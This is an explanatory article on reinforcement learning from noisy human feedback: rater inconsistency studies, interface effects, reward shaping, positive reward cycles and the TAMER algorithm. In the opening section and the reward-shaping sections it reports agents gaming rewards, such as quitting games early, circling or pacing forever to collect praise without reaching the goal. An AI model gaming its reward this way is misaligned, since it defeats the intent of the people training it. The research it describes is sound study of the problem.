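# Learning from noisy and inconsistent human feedback: what a person's approval or disapproval tells a reinforcement learner

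## Training an agent from a person's judgements

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, its situation changes and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour actions that bring more reward. The approach had its early successes in games, where the score can serve as the reward. It is harder to use when nobody can specify the reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable reward would be for a robot that helps around the house, or for a car in a busy city. They also describe how badly chosen rewards lead agents to accumulate intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or to quit a game early to avoid losing points.

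One way around the problem is to have a person, the teacher, judge what the agent, the learner, does. The teacher praises or scolds the learner, gives it a score or picks the better of two attempts. These judgements contain errors, vary between people and can depend on how the learner has been behaving, so what the learner should conclude from them is less obvious than it seems. Explaining why takes a little of the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning.

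### The Markov decision process

In a simple example, a small robot moves on a floor of six tiles, in two rows of three. It starts on the top left tile, and a charger is on the top right tile. The robot can move one tile up, down, left or right, and the task ends when it reaches the charger. The move that reaches the charger earns a reward of 10, and every other move earns 0.

A Markov decision process is the standard formal description of a task like this. It has a set of states (the tiles) and a set of actions (the four moves). A transition function P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s,a) gives the reward for that action in that state. The description also includes where the task starts and a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the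 next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. Suppose the robot's current policy is to toss a coin on the starting tile. If the coin lands heads, the robot moves right twice to reach the charger. If it lands tails, the robot takes a longer route there, moving down, right, right and up. Four quantities describe how well the robot is doing.

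The **return** is the total reward from one attempt, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the long route the 10 arrives two moves later, so the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The **Q-value** of an action is the return the learner can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a] = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

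Here E is the average over all random outcomes, and the sum is over all possible next states s′. On the starting tile, going right has a Q-value of 9 and going down has a Q-value of 7.29.

The **value** of a state is the return the learner can expect from that state if it simply follows its policy:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

This is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the learner picks each action. For the coin-tossing robot it is (9 + 7.29)/2, or about 8.15.

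The **advantage** of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would achieve on average from the same state:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Going right has an advantage of about +0.86, and going down has one of about −0.86.

Using a person's judgement as the reward in these formulas can be a mistake. The first step to the right has a reward of zero, even though it is the best move on the floor, so a bystander who says "good" at that moment is not reporting R(s,a). The remark fits the Q-value or the advantage much better, since both take account of where the move leads.

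The advantage also changes as the learner improves. Once the robot always goes right, the value of the starting tile rises to 9. Going right then has an advantage of 0, and going down drops to −1.71, although the floor and the charger are the same as before. Advantage can instead be measured against the best possible policy, which doesn't change as the learner improves. This optimal advantage is never above zero, because no action is better than the best one available.

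### What a reward is supposed to be

A reinforcement learner aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The theory rests on three assumptions about the reward.

In the usual formulation of reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed function of state and action. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward as a part of the environment that the learner's designer cannot change. The book's example is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, so the same temperature earns the same reward on the first day and on the thousandth.

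A hand-written reward function can score any combination of state and action at any time, as often as required. This matters because a learner may need a very large number of attempts.

The agent's goal is to maximise the reward. The reward defines the task, so a policy that collects more of it is by definition better, however odd its behaviour may look.

Kaufmann and colleagues think it is usually impractical for a person to replace the reward function by scoring every action. Scoring takes a great deal of effort, the learner has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give numerical scores consistently. A patient enough teacher might overcome the first two problems, but whether the scores would mean the same thing as rewards is a separate question.

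### Four kinds of human input

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes teaching that requires the teacher to carry out the task from teaching that does not. In a **demonstration**, the teacher does the task and the learner copies. A teacher can give **evaluative feedback** without doing the task, by judging how good the learner's behaviour was, but this leaves open what the learner should have done instead. The feedback can be a number between −1 and 1, a plain right or wrong, or a spoken "Bravo!", and researchers have collected it through buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity. A **correction** also comes after the learner has acted, but it supplies the better action, either as an instruction or by the teacher stepping in and doing it.

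In a **comparison**, the teacher sees two or more attempts and picks the one they prefer. Najar and Chetouani reasonably classify this as evaluative feedback, since a comparison doesn't show the learner what to do either. But when someone calls a single attempt "good", the learner can't see what standard they are using, whereas someone who prefers attempt A to attempt B has explicitly judged A against B. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, this is the main strength of comparisons, and their main weakness is that each one carries little information.

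Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, relies heavily on comparisons. The teacher, usually a paid annotator, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then commonly reduce the scale to a choice between A and B and train a second model, the reward model, to predict it. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert points out that this task is much simpler than the six-tile floor. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode then ends, with no next state and usually no discount.

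Language models also learn from demonstrations. Early assistants were first trained on answers that people had written to a set of prompts, but according to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human writing at that stage. Academic studies find that comparisons made by a model work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset.

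Evaluative feedback reaches language models mostly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a Meta chat system that lets users talk to invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of replies, answered set questions about quality and rewrote the poor replies, while users went on reacting to the live system. The team found the users' signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and made the annotators' rankings the main source of reward. They tried models of several user signals and kept two, whether the user carried on the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up, but used these only to select examples for further training. They write that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning itself remains an open question.

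Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combined several kinds of human input to train robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. The underlying model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Robots then attempted the tasks themselves, while an expert watched some of the attempts and took over the controls when something went wrong. Each attempt was also labelled a success or a failure.

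That label is about the simplest evaluative feedback there is, and the team turned it into an ordinary reward: −1 for every step, 0 for the last step of a successful attempt and a large penalty for the last step of a failed one. A separate network learned to predict the return from the camera images, which for successful attempts depends only on the number of steps left. The team estimated each action's advantage by adding the rewards over the next few steps to the predicted value of the state the robot had then reached, and subtracting the predicted value of the state it had started from. During training they tagged each action according to whether its advantage exceeded a threshold, so that afterwards they could instruct the robot to produce actions of the kind tagged as above it. On some of the hardest tasks this more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the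 failure rate. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the same method to humanoid robots in shops.

Live scoring, in which a person rates the learner from moment to moment, is mainly a research method. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) applies it to agents that learn visual tasks. Because people's standards shift during a session, the method converts scores given close together in time into comparisons instead of taking each score at face value.

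Corrections can also be interpreted in different ways, with more at stake. Amin and colleagues gave every human correction the "better" tag, whatever their network predicted. They call this reasonable on the assumption that experts always correct well, but admit elsewhere that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. The assumption looks weaker for humanoid robots, whose many joints and dexterous hands are hard to control remotely. *ROVE* (2026) reports that operators' interventions on these robots are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong, and uses a learned value function to learn a good policy from data of mixed quality. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) instead treats a correction as a comparison in which the operator's action was preferable to the robot's from the same starting point. This can be true even of a clumsy intervention, which only has to be better than what the robot was about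 to do.

When an operator takes over the controls, one system records a good action, another records evidence of uncertain quality and a third records a preference. The systems record the same act differently because their engineers made different assumptions about what it means.

### One decision, three actions

Praise and blame leave even more room for this than corrections do, because they contain so little information. A very small task can show the problem. A kitchen robot with a clean glass can leave it in the sink, stand it on the worktop or put it away in the cupboard. These actions are worth 0, 5 and 8 respectively, and the task ends after the robot chooses one. The teacher wants the glass in the cupboard. The robot does not see these values and must learn from the teacher's reactions alone.

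Since nothing follows the decision, an action's Q-value equals its reward. Its advantage still depends on the policy it is measured against. Picking at random among the three actions gives an expected return of 13/3, or about 4.33, while the best policy gives a return of 8.

| Action | Reward and Q-value | Advantage when the learner picks at random | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −4.33 | −8 |
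| Second | 5 | +0.67 | −3 |
| Third | 8 | +3.67 | 0 |

A sensible teacher could praise or criticise the second action, because it has some value and is slightly better than a random choice, but is worse than the action the best policy would choose.

If the learner takes the second action and the teacher says "good", the learner can treat that as a reward, a label, a message or a comparison with what came before. Researchers have built learners on all four interpretations, and each yields a different algorithm. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) accordingly places methods that learn from the same kind of praise in separate classes: some replace the reward with a model of the teacher's feedback, some treat the feedback as a label on the action, and some treat it as an advantage.

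If "good" is a reward, the learner should try to collect more of it, and it has no reason to switch to the third action unless that action earns more praise than the second. If "good" is a label, it is evidence that the second action is the right one. Here the label is wrong, and the learner must rely on more accurate labels to outweigh it. If "good" is a message, its meaning depends on the teacher's habits, and it is stronger evidence from someone who is nearly always silent than from someone who praises every half-decent attempt. If "good" is a comparison, it means only that the second action was better than the learner's usual choice. The learner should then take that action more often for now, but expect praise for it to stop once it has found the third.

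## Ways in which human feedback differs from a fixed reward

With a fixed reward, the kitchen robot earns 5 every time it stands the clean glass on the worktop, even the hundredth time. A person watching might say "good" at first, lose patience by the fiftieth attempt, press the wrong button now and then, and leave before the end. Some of this variation is noise that disappears as the learner collects more feedback, but some of it persists, so the causes need separating.

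### Eight departures

One way to separate them is to write down everything that a piece of feedback f could depend on:

f = h(s, a, c, i, π, t) + ε

A textbook reward depends only on the state s and the action a. A person's judgement can also depend on the context c, the teacher i, the learner's policy π and the time t. Their feedback can be written as h(s, a, c, i, π, t) + ε, where h is the teacher's settled judgement and ε is a random error with mean zero. Feedback can also arrive late, or not at all.

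| Departure | Definition | Property of a reward that it breaks | Does more feedback average it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The response strays from the teacher's own settled judgement, in no consistent direction | The same action in the same state always earns the same number | Yes, if the slips are independent |
| Systematic error | The settled judgement is itself wrong about which action serves the goal | A policy that collects more reward is by definition better | No, the learner becomes surer of the wrong answer |
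| Dependence on context | The judgement changes with something outside the state and action, such as the interface | Only the state and action matter | Only across the contexts in the data, and the average may suit none of them |
| Differences between teachers | Two teachers judge the same behaviour differently | There is one reward function | Not with more feedback from one teacher; more teachers give a crowd average |
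| Dependence on the learner | The judgement of the same action changes with how the learner has been behaving, or with what the teacher thinks it can do | The reward stays the same while the learner improves | No, older feedback refers to an older policy |
| Drift | The teacher's standard changes over time | The reward is the same on the first day and the thousandth | No, the average blends old and new standards |
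| Decay | The teacher responds less and less often | The reward is available whenever the learner acts | No, there is less and less to average |
| Delay | The response comes after the learner has moved on | Each reward belongs to a known action | A constant delay is easy to subtract, but a varying one credits the wrong actions |

Random error is the easiest to deal with. If a teacher presses the wrong button one time in five, and each slip is independent, a majority vote over eleven judgements of the same action is wrong only about 1% of the time. But if the teacher mistakenly believes that the worktop is the best place for the glass, eleven judgements will only make the learner more confident of the mistake.

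Averaging over several teachers can also hide disagreement between them. If half the household gives the cupboard 10 and the worktop 2, and the other half does the reverse, both places average 6. The learner then rates them equally, although everyone in the house prefers one to the other.

It can be hard to tell from the feedback alone which departure has occurred. A teacher who scores the same behaviour 7 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon may have made a mistake, raised their standards or seen a better attempt in between. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list possible causes, many of them familiar from survey research. Respondents tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, favour the first or last option on a list, and repeat one answer to finish sooner. Habits like these and misunderstandings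 of the task produce systematic error. Distraction probably causes more random error, while a tired annotator may make more mistakes and also apply a different standard.

Much of this list is still conjecture when applied to reinforcement learning. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues knew of no study that had measured the effect of fatigue on this kind of feedback. Researchers often test their algorithms on simulated teachers, which compute their answers from a known reward and so are always prompt and consistent. These tests cost little and compare algorithms fairly, but they leave out most of the ways human feedback differs from a fixed reward unless researchers program them in.

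### How far people agree with themselves

In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how often people contradict themselves. They recruited 90 online workers to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Each worker watched 200 three-second clips without being told that the second hundred were the same as the first. Half the workers rated the clips "good" or "bad", and the other half scored them from 0 to 10. The clips were recordings, so the workers could not change the robot's behaviour.

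The workers who chose between "good" and "bad" gave a repeated clip the same answer 76.3% of the time. Those who gave scores on an eleven-point scale repeated them exactly 25.2% of the time, came within one point 58.2% of the time, and came within two points 77.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as binary answers if small mismatches don't count. A two-point margin is generous, but random scores would fall within it only about 40% of the time, while random binary answers would agree half the time.

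Some of the workers' opinions changed during the task. Between the first hundred clips and the second, feedback changed significantly for 15 of the 45 workers giving binary answers and 27 of the 45 giving scores. This happened within about half an hour, on one of the simplest tasks a robot can do. If every contradiction were instead a random slip, agreement of 76.3% would mean that each answer matched the worker's settled opinion about 86% of the time, and more repetitions would soon reveal that opinion.

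Workers differed from one another even more. On average, a worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scorers, and a worker's binary answers differed significantly from those of 58% of the others who gave binary answers. They had all watched the same clips, so the robot's behaviour cannot explain the differences.

The team's remedy, STEADY, assumes that each person's scores come from two overlapping groups, one for behaviour they like and one for behaviour they don't. It puts each new score in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. It then gives the score more weight if it lies on the side of its group away from the other group, and less if it lies between the two groups. To test STEADY, the team trained a separate controller on each worker's feedback using TAMER, an algorithm that treats human feedback as the reward. They then ran each controller ten times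 on the real robot.

A run could earn between −50 and 14 points. On average, STEADY beat binary feedback by 4.22 points and raw scores by 5.12, so raw scores were slightly less useful than a plain "good" or "bad". The extra information in a score helped only after rescaling, and the method of rescaling mattered. Comparing each score with the average of the worker's last twenty also adapts to the person, but it did worst of all.

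### Different but reasonable strategies

A person who gives consistent feedback can still teach a particular learner poorly. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this with the card game Set in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*. Each card has four features (number, shape, colour and fill), each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three.

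The 36 participants each watched a robot play on eight boards of twelve cards, with exactly one set on each board. They tried each board themselves, saw the solution, and then watched the robot make several wrong selections before it found the set. They scored each of the robot's selections from 1 to 10. The team had scripted the robot's moves, so everyone judged the same 34 selections, and the participants knew that the robot would not learn from their scores during the session.

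A wrong selection can be nearly right because it includes some of the cards in the solution (the number c) or because it satisfies the rule for some of the features (the number f). For example, a selection with two of the right cards and a third that breaks the rule for every feature has c = 2 and f = 0. Three wrong cards that satisfy the rule for number, shape and colour have c = 0 and f = 3. Either is a sensible reason to give partial credit, and the instructions gave neither priority.

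To find out what each participant was rewarding, the team fitted a linear regression to their scores:

score = β₀ + β_c·c + β_f·f

On average, these simple formulas accounted for 84% of the variation in a person's scores (a mean R² of 0.84), and 61% in the worst case. Nine people scored only by the number of correct cards, seven only by the number of satisfied rules, and twenty by both. Interviews with the participants afterwards were consistent with these results.

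The groups are a little rough, because "only" means that the other weight was not statistically significant, and 34 scores is not much data. Eight of the 34 scores were for correct selections, which nearly always received a 10, so a good fit was easier to achieve. Still, a formula this simple would not fit so well if the scores were mostly random error.

The team then tested whether the choice of strategy affects learning. A neural network needs far more examples than a person can score, so they used each participant's formula to score selections on 10 million simulated boards, each reduced to eight cards. They trained one network per participant. The networks received only the cards as input, not the values of c and f. On 1,000 new boards, each network chose the selection it predicted would score highest. The networks found the set 62.9% of the time on average, with results ranging from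 3.2% to 100%. Guessing would succeed on about 1.8% of the boards.

The size of this gap is surprising because, as long as neither weight is negative, all these strategies give their highest score to the correct set, so a perfect learner would do equally well with any of them. The feedback came from formulas, since nobody could judge 10 million boards by hand, so it contained no slips or drift. Presumably some scoring rules are harder for this network to learn. A network can work out how many rules a selection satisfies from the three chosen cards alone, but to count the correct cards it must first find the solution on the board. The results cover only one game and one type of network, so it is hard to say how large the gap would be elsewhere.

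Knowing more about machine learning, AI or Set did not significantly predict whose strategy worked better, although 36 people may have been too few to show an effect. Other traits may matter more. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people six short cognitive tests, then had each spend ten minutes guiding agents in a bowling game and two maze games. The 15 people with the best test scores trained better agents, and two tests of spatial reasoning were the strongest predictors.

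The trainer's reaction time also mattered in one of the maze games, a chase. The team had corrected for delay by shifting everyone's feedback earlier by the same amount, two seconds for bowling and one second for the mazes. They suggest that quicker trainers did better in the chase because their feedback matched the right moments more closely. If so, a correction based on the typical person puts slower trainers at a disadvantage.

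People's ratings are also associated with their personal background. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, set up a screen in the atrium of a university building, where 46 people rated simulated robots that were assembling a nut or preparing coffee. The ratings ran from −2 to 2 and correlated at 0.56 with a computed reward. When the team sorted both the ratings and the rewards into negative, neutral and positive, the categories matched only 51.8% of the time. Some of that mismatch may come from the computed reward itself, which the team inferred from expert demonstrations.

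The participants' education and their experience with robots were the traits most closely related to their ratings. A model given participants' questionnaire answers predicted the ratings better than one given only the reward. This is consistent with the result from the card game, because a trait can affect how generously people score without affecting how useful the scores are to a learner.

### The interface and the robot's appearance

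Parts of the context, such as the buttons on the screen and the robot's face, might change the feedback a person gives without changing how good an action is. There is little evidence so far on whether they do.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual "good" and "bad" buttons with a window in which the trainer moves the mouse up or down to give a continuous rating. In the maze games, agents trained this way had success rates up to 50 percentage points higher than those trained with buttons. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because only the new method added the game's own reward to the human feedback.

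*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used one interface to compare behaviours in pairs and another to compare them in groups, for 21 minutes each. The group interface led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, the group interface would still do better in at least seven sessions about one time in six, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

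*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) describes a pilot study in which only the robot's face varied. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot picking up a soft toy and pressed one key to praise it and another to criticise it. A tablet on the robot's head showed either large eyes set low on the face, which most people found cute, or small eyes set higher up. Participants gave 2.65 times as much praise as criticism to the cute robot and 1.71 times as much to the other. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061).

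If the effect is real, more data would not remove it. Everyone who trains the cute robot sees the same face, so they would all be biased toward generous feedback, and these biases would not cancel out.

### What people expect of the learner

There is stronger evidence that a robot's record affects how people supervise it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and redirect it at any time. The robot headed for the right hole in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a script and everyone received the full payment.

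People stepped in more readily with the competent robot than with the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust the competent robot and let its mistakes through. People failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. When the robot's movements were reasonably easy to read, people also stepped in sooner with the competent robot.

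Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. The timing of the missed mistakes is evidence against fatigue as an explanation. People supervising the incompetent robot had three times as many mistakes to correct, but participants missed more mistakes in the first half of the session than in the second, and fatigue would produce the opposite.

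Some algorithms treat the absence of a correction as approval. For these, a missed correction does more harm than a needless one, because it teaches the robot that a failure was fine, whereas a needless correction still shows it a correct placement. Missed corrections were more common with the incompetent robot, which had more to learn. Under such an algorithm, its average supervisor would have approved about five bad placements. The competent robot's average supervisor would have approved fewer than one, but would also have interrupted about five good ones.

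Comparisons can also depend on the learner, and sometimes they should. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes drifts out of its lane. A teacher comparing clips of the two routes therefore has to guess how well the car will drive after training.

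In their simplest version, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice that wins or loses 10. The teacher should prefer the risky action only if the learner will make the winning choice more than half the time. In their experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. This dependence on the learner is useful if the teacher's belief is accurate, because a teacher who assumed perfect driving would send a mediocre driver along the cliff.

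### Models of people that are personal, contextual and dynamic

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that reinforcement learning needs more realistic models of people. The title refers to a common model in which a person usually picks the better of two options and makes more mistakes when they are close in value. This model allows for random error but leaves out the other ways in which human feedback differs from a fixed reward.

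Some researchers want models of human feedback to account for the person, the setting and changes over time. A conscientious person may judge an agent differently from a careless one, and people's expertise affects which situations they can judge. Feedback also depends on the setting; for example, a doctor is likely to check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. The models should also be updated as teacher and learner gain knowledge and as the teacher's energy and motivation vary.

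Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) later stated this position more formally in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each piece of feedback as depending on a "feedback state" with three parts: the person, including what they know and how tired they are; the interface, including what it shows and allows; and the agent. This is a useful list of what a model might include, but a learner would still have to estimate all of it.

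Lindner and El-Assady concede that more realistic models of human feedback will probably make reinforcement learning harder. Researchers use simple models mainly to keep the learning problem manageable, and it is unclear how to find a good policy without unbiased feedback about the reward. Lindner and El-Assady also note that attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

In the card game, each participant's formula has three numbers. If those numbers could differ across four contexts and change once during the session, there would be 24 to estimate, but each participant gave only 34 scores in about an hour. The researchers could also calculate c for every selection because they knew where the set was. A robot still learning the game would have to work out both the rules and the teacher's habits from the same few scores.

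A reinforcement learner may not need a full model of the person giving feedback. Fang and colleagues showed that a questionnaire covering six areas of a person's background and character helps to predict that person's ratings, but did not show that it helps to train a robot. STEADY produced better robot controllers using only each worker's scores.

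## Feedback read as a reward to be maximised

The simplest thing to do with a teacher's "good" is to turn it into a number and let an ordinary reinforcement learner maximise it. If the task already has a reward R, the learner can add the feedback F to it:

R′ = R + F

Adding a person's feedback to the task's reward, R, is a form of reward shaping. Engineers also often shape rewards by adding small bonuses for progress, because a learner that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal can take a very long time to find the goal by chance. When the task has no reward of its own, R is zero and the learner learns from the feedback alone.

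### Which additions are safe

A bonus meant to help can also change which policy earns the most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses never do this. Their method gives every state a number Φ(s), the potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

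Over a whole attempt, the potential of each state along the way appears in the discounted total twice, with opposite signs, and cancels out. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The learner's choices cannot affect that number, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless more is known about the task, any bonus that doesn't fit the formula may make a worse policy score highest. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows some things about how actions lead from one state to another. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with different Q-values. The bonus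 therefore acts like a change to the learner's initial estimates, which later experience can correct.

Human praise is very unlikely to fit the formula. Under a potential-based bonus, a learner that advances and then retreats loses the same amount it gained, apart from a small effect of discounting. A teacher would therefore have to scold every retreat about as strongly as they had praised the advance, for as long as the learner kept moving. The guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, and as Bahrpeyma points out, feedback shifts during training. Researchers have extended the theory to potentials that change over time, but the praise and the scolding would still have to balance.

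### A robot that never arrives

Suppose the small robot from the six-tile floor is now in a corridor, with the charger three steps away. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the charger and −0.5 for each step back, and γ is 0.99. Going straight to the charger earns

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97

and the attempt ends there. The robot could instead step forward and back for ever. Each round trip earns 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 and takes two moves, so the next one counts for 0.99² as much. The total is

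0.505 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

A learner that maximises this reward never reaches the charger. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle, or a positive circuit. Adding the earlier example's reward of 10 for reaching the charger would raise the return of the straight route only to about 12.8. That reward would have to be more than 23 for going there to be the best policy.

A potential-based teacher could use potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0 for the four tiles. The three steps forward would then earn 1.02, 1.01 and 1, and stepping back from the second tile to the first would earn −0.97. Walking straight to the charger and pacing for ever would both earn exactly 3, so the charger's own reward would determine which was better. The first teacher scolded about half as much as the formula requires, a mistake that is easy to miss.

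Engineers make this mistake too. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards its goal, and it drove in circles. Klassen (2016) recounts this example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on Ng and colleagues' paper. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that were not potential-based.

### Incentives or comments

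Teachers might avoid such cycles by instinct, or remove them after seeing the robot pace. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do in a series of experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They reasoned that people who use rewards as incentives should not leave in place a loop that yields a net reward. People who use rewards to comment on whether an action was right have no reason to worry about loops, because a learner that takes the comments as intended won't exploit them.

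In the first experiment, 39 online participants helped train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The scene was a grid of nine tiles. Participants watched 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. They also said which sequences of treatment a dog would prefer to nothing. Thirty-five of the 39 thought a dog would accept two scoldings to get four helpings of praise.

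Ho and colleagues then looked for loops in each person's feedback. Of the 39 participants, 36 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth repeating, usually judged by the participant's own view of what dogs like. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20 on a scale where the largest single reward was 1. Changing the slider's labels made no detectable difference. 36 of 40 people created a loop with purely physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did with purely verbal ones.

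About fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but another sixteen or so rewarded a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Neither hypothesis had predicted this second pattern. A reward maximiser trained by someone in the second group could keep earning reward by walking back and forth on the path without ever reaching the house.

The next experiments followed a single dog over several days, with its improvement scripted in advance. Participants gave smaller rewards as the dog got better, but they didn't stop rewarding it. After two days of perfect performance, the six-step loop still yielded an average reward of +0.67. After seven such days, with a different group of people, the loop's total reward no longer differed significantly from zero. A particular loop might therefore eventually stop yielding reward, but only long after the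 learner had learned the task.

Finally, 540 people trained learners that responded to their feedback. Some of the algorithms maximised the feedback, and others treated it as evidence about which action was correct. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path. Those whose learner treated feedback as evidence were much more successful at getting it into the house, while the maximisers tended to stay outside, where they kept receiving praise. The maximisers were capable of learning the task, since a simulated teacher that punished mistakes and gave a reward only at the house could train every algorithm in the time allowed.

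The participants did not cut the rewards that the maximisers were exploiting. In one version of the experiment, they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that could plan, which were the best at exploiting loops. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder it was for people to train.

This is strong evidence that people's feedback does not work as a reward for a learner that looks ahead, but weaker evidence about what people intend. Someone might mean a treat as an incentive but not foresee the loop, or not work out why the dog keeps turning back. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by accident. They also designed the grid so that sensible feedback would produce a loop, and the learners were cartoon dogs and, in one version, a cartoon child.

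Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. That is hard to explain if punishment is only an incentive. But a learner that treats feedback as a reward to maximise will go wrong whether teachers are communicating well or setting incentives badly, so the distinction matters little to its designer.

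### TAMER

In 2009, Knox and Stone published TAMER, an algorithm that learns from human reward and avoids these loops. It learns to predict the teacher's feedback, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Yu and colleagues used TAMER to turn online workers' ratings into robot controllers.

The prediction is a function Ĥ(s,a), the feedback the learner expects for action a in state s. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, describe a simple version in which Ĥ is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, x(s,a). When feedback h arrives, the learner adjusts the weights w to reduce its error:

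w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s,a)) x(s,a)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. This is ordinary regression, the kind used to fit a line through points. Because similar situations share features, praise on one tile also raises the prediction for its neighbours.

The learner has to know which action the feedback refers to. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, according to MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and by then a fast robot may have done several other things. TAMER divides each signal among the recent actions. An action's share is the probability that the teacher was reacting to it:

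share = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the stretch of time the action occupied

The function f describes how likely each delay is. Suppose every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, and the robot takes a new action every quarter of a second. If the teacher presses "good" just as an action ends, that action gets 8% of the credit, the two before it get 42% each, and the one before those gets 8%. If the teacher presses the button twice, the shares add up, so repeated presses count as stronger praise. When actions are slow, nearly all the credit goes to one of them, so the division hardly matters.

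To choose its next action, the learner compares its predictions for the current state and takes the highest:

a = argmax Ĥ(s,a)

A learner with a discount factor γ of 0 chooses actions only for the immediate feedback it predicts, ignoring where an action leads and what praise might follow later.

This removes the cycle. In the corridor, TAMER compares +1 for a step forward with −0.5 for a step back and goes forward every time, so it reaches the charger in three moves. But a learner can safely ignore the future only if the person has already taken the long term into account when judging each action, an assumption that Karalus and Lindner (2021) state openly in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*. MacGlashan and colleagues make the same point more technically, saying that TAMER's feedback can be understood as samples of the Q-value under the best policy.

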